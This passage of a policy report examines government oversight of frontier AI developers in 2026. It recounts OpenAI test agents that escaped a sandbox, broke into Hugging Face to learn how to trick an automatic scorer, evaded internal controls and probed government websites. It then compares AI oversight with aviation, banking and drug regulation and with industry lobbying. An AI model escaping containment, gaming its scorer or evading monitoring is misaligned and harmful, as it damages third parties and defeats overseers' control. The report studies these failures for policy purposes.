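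The companies at the meeting had suggested changes to a draft, but Axios reports that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have been relying largely on memory. They also left without answers to basic questions, including how long a review would take, who would carry it out and what level of national risk would matter, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). One source said the government had, in effect, defined a frontier model by telling companies that they would know when they were making one.

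In September a White House official said only that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing. The framework gives officials a way to see models before release, which they did not reliably have in April. But a developer that disputes whether its model is covered can decline to take part, and outsiders have no text to check that decision against.

### The Hugging Face breach

The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and by August that gap was conspicuous. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on hacking problems so hard that some may have been impossible. The models ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI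 models and data.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

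The table gives the dates by which officials could have known the main facts about this breach and later incidents. Some officials may have received private warnings earlier.

| Fact | When it happened | How it reached officials or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents were getting around controls inside the company | May and June | OpenAI's report of 26 August | Two to three months |
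| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement | Days |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | 11–13 July | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| The agents had also broken into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing company | July | Modal's technology chief, on 28 July | About two weeks |
| AI agents had tried to hack an Education Department website | 17 June | Outside researchers told the department on 25 September | 100 days |
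| An OpenAI agent in training had reached the public internet | 20 September | OpenAI's report, by 27 September | Up to a week |

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI later accepted that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

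Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, though the company did not yet know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By OpenAI's account, an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

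A Reuters investigation, summarised in the Security Affairs blog post *Reuters* (Paganini, 2026), gave a less flattering account. People familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had not noticed until well after someone had alerted the FBI. They said OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face published its disclosure, and that staff found the evidence in internal logs over the following weekend. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. In both accounts Hugging Face discovered the attack first, so they differ mainly on how much credit OpenAI's monitoring deserves.

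The government therefore learned about the break-in from the victim and, as far as anyone has shown, learned from OpenAI who was responsible. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified federal agencies directly, and the FBI declined its request for comment.

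### Would a reporting law have helped?

If New York's 72-hour reporting rule had been in force and had covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report the 27 June alert by 30 June, more than a week before the main attack began on 8 July. Under California's 15-day limit, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

However, neither state's definition of an incident appears to cover that alert, and Axios reports that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face either. Even under a better definition, reporting would have depended on OpenAI's staff realising that the alert was serious, and they decided to let the test continue. A duty to report only the breach itself would have achieved little, because OpenAI went public a day after finding the evidence, sooner than either deadline would have required.

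### How officials investigated

In a letter dated 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The letter's footnotes cite OpenAI's post, Reuters, Wired and Business Insider, so ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the legislators responsible for cybersecurity were apparently relying on public sources. Senators were still writing to OpenAI for answers in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

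State officials were more forceful. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. A subpoena is slow, but unlike a request for a briefing, it does not depend on the company's goodwill.

The best outside evidence comes from the review by METR and Redwood Research, which received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the missed warnings in May and June or the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. The public therefore knows about OpenAI's own mistakes mostly from OpenAI's report and anonymous sources.

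OpenAI is fairly candid about those mistakes in its report. It discloses that agents also broke into part of the company's own infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, and that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Forlini notes that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The report also has much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's, which came out four weeks earlier.

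### Agents on government websites

The most delayed discovery concerned the government's own computers. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, searched data from two public web services and found AI agents using aggressive methods to collect information from government sites, including those of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. They also found two crude, failed hacking attempts against the US Education Department and Canada's national archive, but no case in which agents had obtained non-public information.

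On 17 June, agents searching for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Transluce, the research nonprofit behind the investigation, notified the department on 25 September. The department reviewed its systems and found no evidence that its services were affected. Transluce considers the methods consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but does not confidently attribute the hacking attempt to the company.

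OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it was reviewing several incidents that took place on federal websites over the summer, and it warned the agencies involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) describes one in which agents found Securities and Exchange Commission information that was already public and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. OpenAI has not confirmed the attempt to hack the Education Department.

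The department's servers received those 200,000 requests, so the government presumably held some evidence of the incident for all 100 days. Officials would have needed a developer's help to learn whose agents had sent the requests, but not to notice unusual traffic. Former officials had also warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Staff with the time and tools to examine web traffic would probably have shortened this delay more than a disclosure law would have.

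### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI decided for itself how much to slow down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking.

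The company also described new monitoring for tests and training runs in which its stronger models can use tools. Automated systems now look for signs of unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers, a considerable addition for a company to accept when no law requires it. But OpenAI named no outside body in the announcement to check the pause or the new controls, and said only that it intended to involve external organisations.

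The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The episode suggests that a written safety case would be of limited use to a regulator that could not test the assumptions behind it.

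Other developers had these problems too. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July in which its agents took unauthorised actions, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Meta said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Endorsing it was partly in their interest, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on, but it also meant asking the government to take on a power that the companies had been exercising by themselves.

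### The September accord

President Trump declined the request. After OpenAI's second pause he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and published a voluntary agreement with them. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and lists its six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

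*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's main commitments. Each company would set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and create a board committee to evaluate the findings. The companies already did some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The text left open turning the commitments into law later.

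The public can read the accord, which is an advantage over the August framework. But its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. According to Rugaber and colleagues, nothing requires a company to show the government an alarming audit, so officials could remain as dependent on voluntary disclosure as they were in July.

Trump defended the arrangement by praising the industry's economic growth and its willingness to police itself. He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amazon's report in June was an example, but companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate a competitor's problems.

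Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia pointed to the recent hacking incidents and doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

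### Lag, knowledge and power in the two cases

The government's lag depended on the type of action. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch, and the White House finished its framework within four months of Anthropic's Mythos announcement. Legislators also moved quickly at first. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed their "kill switch" bill, which would also have the Commerce Department accredit auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill then stalled, seemingly more because legislators were unwilling to pass it than because they were uninformed or slow to draft it.

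The knowledge gap probably weakened oversight of OpenAI. Nobody in government is known to have heard about the warnings in May and June, when intervention might have prevented the breach. But OpenAI's management may not have understood how important the warnings were either, in which case the company could not have reported the danger. Regular inspections or a permanent outside monitor might have done more than a duty to report, provided that whoever did the checking was better than OpenAI's on-call staff at spotting which alerts mattered.

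Both developers made decisions that affected many people outside their companies, including whether to release Mythos and when to resume training after a breach. These decisions support the claim that frontier AI gives developers power. The evidence that government ignorance gave them this power is weaker, because federal officials knew about OpenAI's breach by late July and the president chose a voluntary accord two months later. The June directive also shows that developers keep their discretion only while the government chooses not to intervene.

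Two cases can't show how often any of this happens. Both involved American companies, hacking and the same administration, and they are well known because something went publicly wrong. A developer that quietly told officials about a danger, and fixed it with their help, would leave no public record of this kind. No one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April, either.

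It is also unclear why the government treated the two companies so differently. It shut down Anthropic's newest models over a weakness that, by Anthropic's account, had led to no harm, but took no comparable public step against OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company. In late July, Altman was in Washington pushing for the rapid release of OpenAI's latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) identified it as the model that had just hacked Hugging Face. Officials may have considered a model already in public use more urgent than a test that had ended. The White House's hostility toward Anthropic may also have contributed. The government has not released the Commerce Department's internal records of the June decision, which might settle the question.

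## Comparisons with aviation, banking and medicine

In May and June 2026, while OpenAI's agents were getting around the company's internal controls, no American regulator had staff inside the company or a legal right to see its test results. Aviation, banking and drug regulators have had that kind of access for decades. These regulators still know less than the companies they oversee, and official inquiries into their worst failures show in detail what they missed and why.

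### Aviation: Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing submits certification plans, each explaining how it will show that some part of the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. On delegated plans, Boeing engineers do the tests and analysis, and other Boeing employees approve the results on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then certifies the whole aircraft.

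This lets the regulator use people who know the aircraft intimately. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated programme, while the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, let it move the tail stabiliser about four times as far, and allowed a single sensor to trigger it.

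The FAA, or the part of it that needed to know, did not hear several important facts:

- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session and did not pass the result on.
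- FAA flight test staff knew about the 2016 redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.
- Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training officials about MCAS. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any.

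An international team of aviation regulators found in 2019 that information about MCAS was scattered across many documents, and that nobody had assessed the software as a complete function. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The employees who might have objected worked for Boeing, and 39 percent of those who answered a 2016 company survey said they perceived undue pressure.

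The FAA had much better information after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

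### Banking: examiners and stress tests

Bank examiners are government employees, and some work on site at the largest American banks for years. They read internal risk reports, question managers and go through loan files. Banks are more willing to share information because examiners keep it confidential. If examiners find a problem, they can issue a formal finding that requires the bank to fix it. If the bank doesn't, they can lower its rating or seek an enforcement order.

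Before the 2008 crisis, bank examiners found many problems but forced banks to fix too few of them. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender, between 2004 and 2008. The office kept rating the bank as fundamentally sound until early 2008. The bank collapsed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

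The office depended on fees from the lenders it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15 percent of them. Lenders could also switch regulators, as Countrywide, another big mortgage lender, did when it moved to the office in 2007. A regulator that may lose a seventh of its income by being strict has a clear reason to be lenient, however much its examiners know. Congress later abolished the office.

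Stress tests check whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, collects detailed data on each bank's loans, and uses its own models to estimate the losses. A bank that would have too little capital left must raise more or pay out less to shareholders. In the first big test, in 2009, the Fed applied one scenario to 19 banks, published the results and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors, who had been guessing which banks were hiding losses, now had independent estimates they could compare.

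But a stress test can miss any danger that isn't in the scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had rates falling or staying near zero, and the bank wasn't due to take its first test until 2024 anyway.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, examiners had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to act on the problems they did find. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and moving it to a supervisory team for larger banks delayed its ratings. Managers had also changed assumptions in its internal models, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller. Depositors withdrew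 more than $40 billion in a single day.

This is probably the older case closest to frontier AI, because the company grew faster than its supervision and controlled some of the measurements. Resident examiners might well have seen OpenAI's security alert on 27 June, but it is much less certain that they would have stopped the test.

### Medicine: proof before sale

A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. After laboratory and animal studies, the company normally tests the drug on people in three phases, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. It submits data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors can also visit the trial sites.

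When a company has to prove that its product is safe, a regulator can hold the product back without knowing what is wrong with it. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let the drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it, kept sending the application back because the safety evidence was poor. She did not yet know that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs work.

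Once a drug is on sale, the regulator loses much of this advantage. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller, in 1999. The next year its maker, Merck, submitted a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on another painkiller. The FDA could not simply order a new warning, and the label did not change until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further studies.

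Since 1992 companies have also paid for much of the review. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

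The fees raise the worry that the FDA now depends on the companies it regulates. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the companies, including review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. Still, fees are less corrupting here than they were in banking, because a drug company that dislikes a decision can't switch to another American regulator and take its fees along, as a lender could before 2008.

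*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, which is about $10 million, with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends overseeing drugs. If five AI developers each paid the FDA's drug fee for one model a year, they would contribute about $23 million, more than twice CAISI's budget.

### The proposals of late 2026

Several American proposals borrow from these arrangements. None was law in late November, and some do not yet have a published bill.

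| Proposal | Main mechanism | Closest comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use | Drug approval | Outline published 19 November; bill text to follow |
| Report commissioned by Governor Newsom | State-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously | Delegated certification, with outsiders in place of employees | Recommendations published 18 November; legislation promised for January |
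| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | Government experts set hazard levels; federal examiners work inside developers | Nuclear hazard categories and bank examiners | Policy framework |
| Dedicated AI agency | One expert body with a safety mandate | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Proposal by a senator-elect |

The descriptions of the testers and auditors come from Kornbluh, and the official announcements are vaguer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It quotes Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on having outsiders check companies' work, but doesn't mention who would assign them.

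A tester assigned by the government does not have to please the developer to get the next contract. The 737 MAX and Washington Mutual show how badly oversight can go when the checker depends on the company. A system modeled on drug approval would also need a clear default for when testers run out of time. If the model could then go on sale, developers would have less reason to supply good evidence quickly.

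*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a California plan for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards, and could order an emergency shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). California has already passed laws on verification organisations and a registry of auditors, so part of the legal framework is in place (*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, StateScoop, 2026).

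Licensed auditors would be an improvement on Boeing's arrangement because they would not be the developer's employees, but they could still become dependent on developers if developers chose and paid them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would reduce that dependence. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, has a weaker safeguard. It would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the GAO would report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry, according to the blog analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*.

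Kelly's plan appears to be the one in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). It would give standards experts, national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each. Federal examiners would have full access to developers' facilities and models while the models were being built, but only for national security purposes.

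A government scale would stop each developer from defining "Critical" for itself. But Boeing had official hazard categories and still put MCAS in the wrong one. The framework does not specify who would assign each model to a level, and examiners would need authority to overrule the developer.

Examiners who stay for years may come to see things the developer's way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also keeps inspectors at power plants, moves them within seven years, and federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Publishing examiners' findings would also help. Bank examiners' findings are secret, so outsiders usually learn that supervisors were too patient only after a bank fails. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper on private evaluators with access like that of employees, recommends detailed public reports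 at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, wants an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A single agency could build expertise and would make it harder to lobby several departments at once. Kornbluh would give the agency its own source of funding, and default rules that take effect if it misses its deadlines. It might not be very independent because, as she points out, the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Critics of the nuclear model can point out that the commission approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and the Three Mile Island accident had a lot to do with that.

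Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have voluntarily agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that British law also lacked, among other things, statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop dangerous development.

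### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft and drugs change slowly. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012 and got its certificate in March 2017. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient while it is on sale. But a frontier developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or remove a restriction within days, so a certificate could soon be out of date. Continuous oversight, as in the California plan, suits AI better than a single approval, but it needs more staff.

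Regulators can also estimate how often a drug harms people. If nobody in a trial of n patients has a particular side effect, regulators can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore suggests a rate below one in 1,000. To show in the same way that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses, testers would need three million uses without a disaster.

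Even three million tests might not be enough, because the formula assumes that they resemble later use. Hackers look for the prompt most likely to defeat a safeguard, whereas patients don't try to make a drug fail. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

In aviation, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimate its probability from the failure rates of the parts involved, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

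Testing methods are therefore much less mature in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the main requirements in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Krywko similarly reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This makes Kelly's six-month deadline look ambitious, although experts could publish rough hazard levels and revise them.

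The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because good tests are lacking and verifiers could develop new ones faster than a government office. The bill it supports would require verifiers to report to the federal testing centre at least twice a year and let attorneys general ask a court to block a dangerous release. Competition among verifiers might well produce better tests, but it might also produce easier ones unless the government regularly checked their work.

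Regulators can usually withdraw a dangerous aircraft or drug. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and US airlines did not fly passengers on it again until late 2020. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and regulators cannot recall every copy. The case for safety checks before release is therefore stronger for these models than for aircraft.

But waiting until release to test an AI model may be too late. A drug in a company's laboratory poses little danger to the public, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a model law from an advocacy group, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys a covered system. Some testing would still have to happen at the developer, in an environment secure enough to contain a model whose abilities nobody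 has measured yet.

### Would licensing protect the biggest developers?

Licensing can keep out competitors, as Peltzman argued about drug approval. A start-up may run out of money while waiting for permission, but an established company can keep selling its previous model.

Support from large companies makes critics more suspicious. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act and has been discussing an industry standards body with Anthropic and Google. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. But the industry is divided. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

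Rules can exempt companies too small to build the most dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's duties vary with the size of the developer, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Review also looks less expensive when compared with the cost of training. A $5 million review would add 2.5 percent to the cost of a model that took $200 million to train.

Delay is a bigger problem than fees, and a high threshold doesn't help a new company that crosses it. Deadlines for reviewers would limit the harm from delay, though the drug industry's experience suggests they can also lead to rushed decisions. A government could review new entrants first without lowering the safety standard for them.

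A standard seems most likely to protect incumbents if they write it themselves. FINRA is a poor precedent for that because, as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out, it enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version without that supervision could let the largest developers decide what their future competitors must prove.

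## Power between companies and the state

A company can turn expertise into power by writing the standard that future competitors must meet. Companies can also spend money to influence politicians. Even without lobbying, they can rely on structural power, the influence they have because others depend on what they make or invest.

These kinds of power depend on private knowledge to different degrees. A company can pay for advertisements against a candidate without knowing anything its opponents don't, so a disclosure law wouldn't make the advertisements less effective. However, a company that wants to choose how everyone measures AI progress benefits greatly from figures that nobody else can see.

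### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more individually. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, nearly three times as much as before, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

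Campaign donations are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the November midterms. That is 18 times the yearly appropriation of CAISI, the federal AI testing body. Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that don't have to name their donors. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political spending, compares the donors' methods to those of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on recent elections to fend off regulation.

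The donors disagree about AI regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish legislators who propose them. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The head of one AI safety nonprofit therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation. Still, a few companies and investors are paying for much of the public argument about how to regulate them.

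Money buys access to officials. In a 2016 experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of those members had donated to campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

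Access to officials may become more valuable as AI makes written arguments cheaper to produce. Companies and citizens can comment on proposed federal rules, and *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) points out that a detailed comment used to be expensive to write. The expense showed officials that the sender had something at stake. AI can now write an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, so agencies may start to ignore all comments. If they do, people who can get a meeting will have an even bigger advantage over those who can only write in.

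State legislators have found that they can easily check what lobbyists tell them by comparing notes. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat in which nine legislators from seven states compare what they have heard and share draft bills. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, started it after he and others noticed that lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling different people different things. Regulators use a similar method when they compare one company's costs with its rivals'.

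The chat also influenced New York's RAISE Act, according to Bores. He says he and his co-sponsor dropped the section on outside audits, which he considered "weakened", partly because other members of the chat feared that a weak version would become the most any state could pass. Lobbying may therefore not be the only reason the act has no outside audits. The chat has no Republican members, so it can't help with bills that need votes from both parties.

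### SB 1047, from first draft to replacement

Scott Wiener, a California state senator who belongs to the chat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The table compares his first draft with the version that passed and with SB 53, the law that replaced it.

| | First draft, February 2024 | Version passed, August 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous abilities before training, or follow strict safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
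| Overseer | A new state division for frontier models | A new board in an existing agency | The existing emergency services office |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation | $1 million |

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators changed it, and in August they made several of the changes Anthropic wanted. They dropped the new division, removed perjury charges for false safety statements, and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some academics also feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing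 open models.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a certain size. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care, to be able to shut their models down, or to hire outside auditors every year. The maximum fine under the vetoed bill would have been about $10 million or more, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

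The industry's objections therefore seem to have influenced the outcome more than Newsom's objection to size thresholds did. But a more innocent explanation is that SB 53 largely followed the approach of an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, which had also recommended greater transparency.

Secret knowledge apparently had little to do with the outcome. The public argument was about costs, legal liability and whether companies would leave California, and both sides could read the bill. The companies failed to stop it in the legislature, but they only needed to persuade the governor, who could veto it.

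### Influence without lobbying

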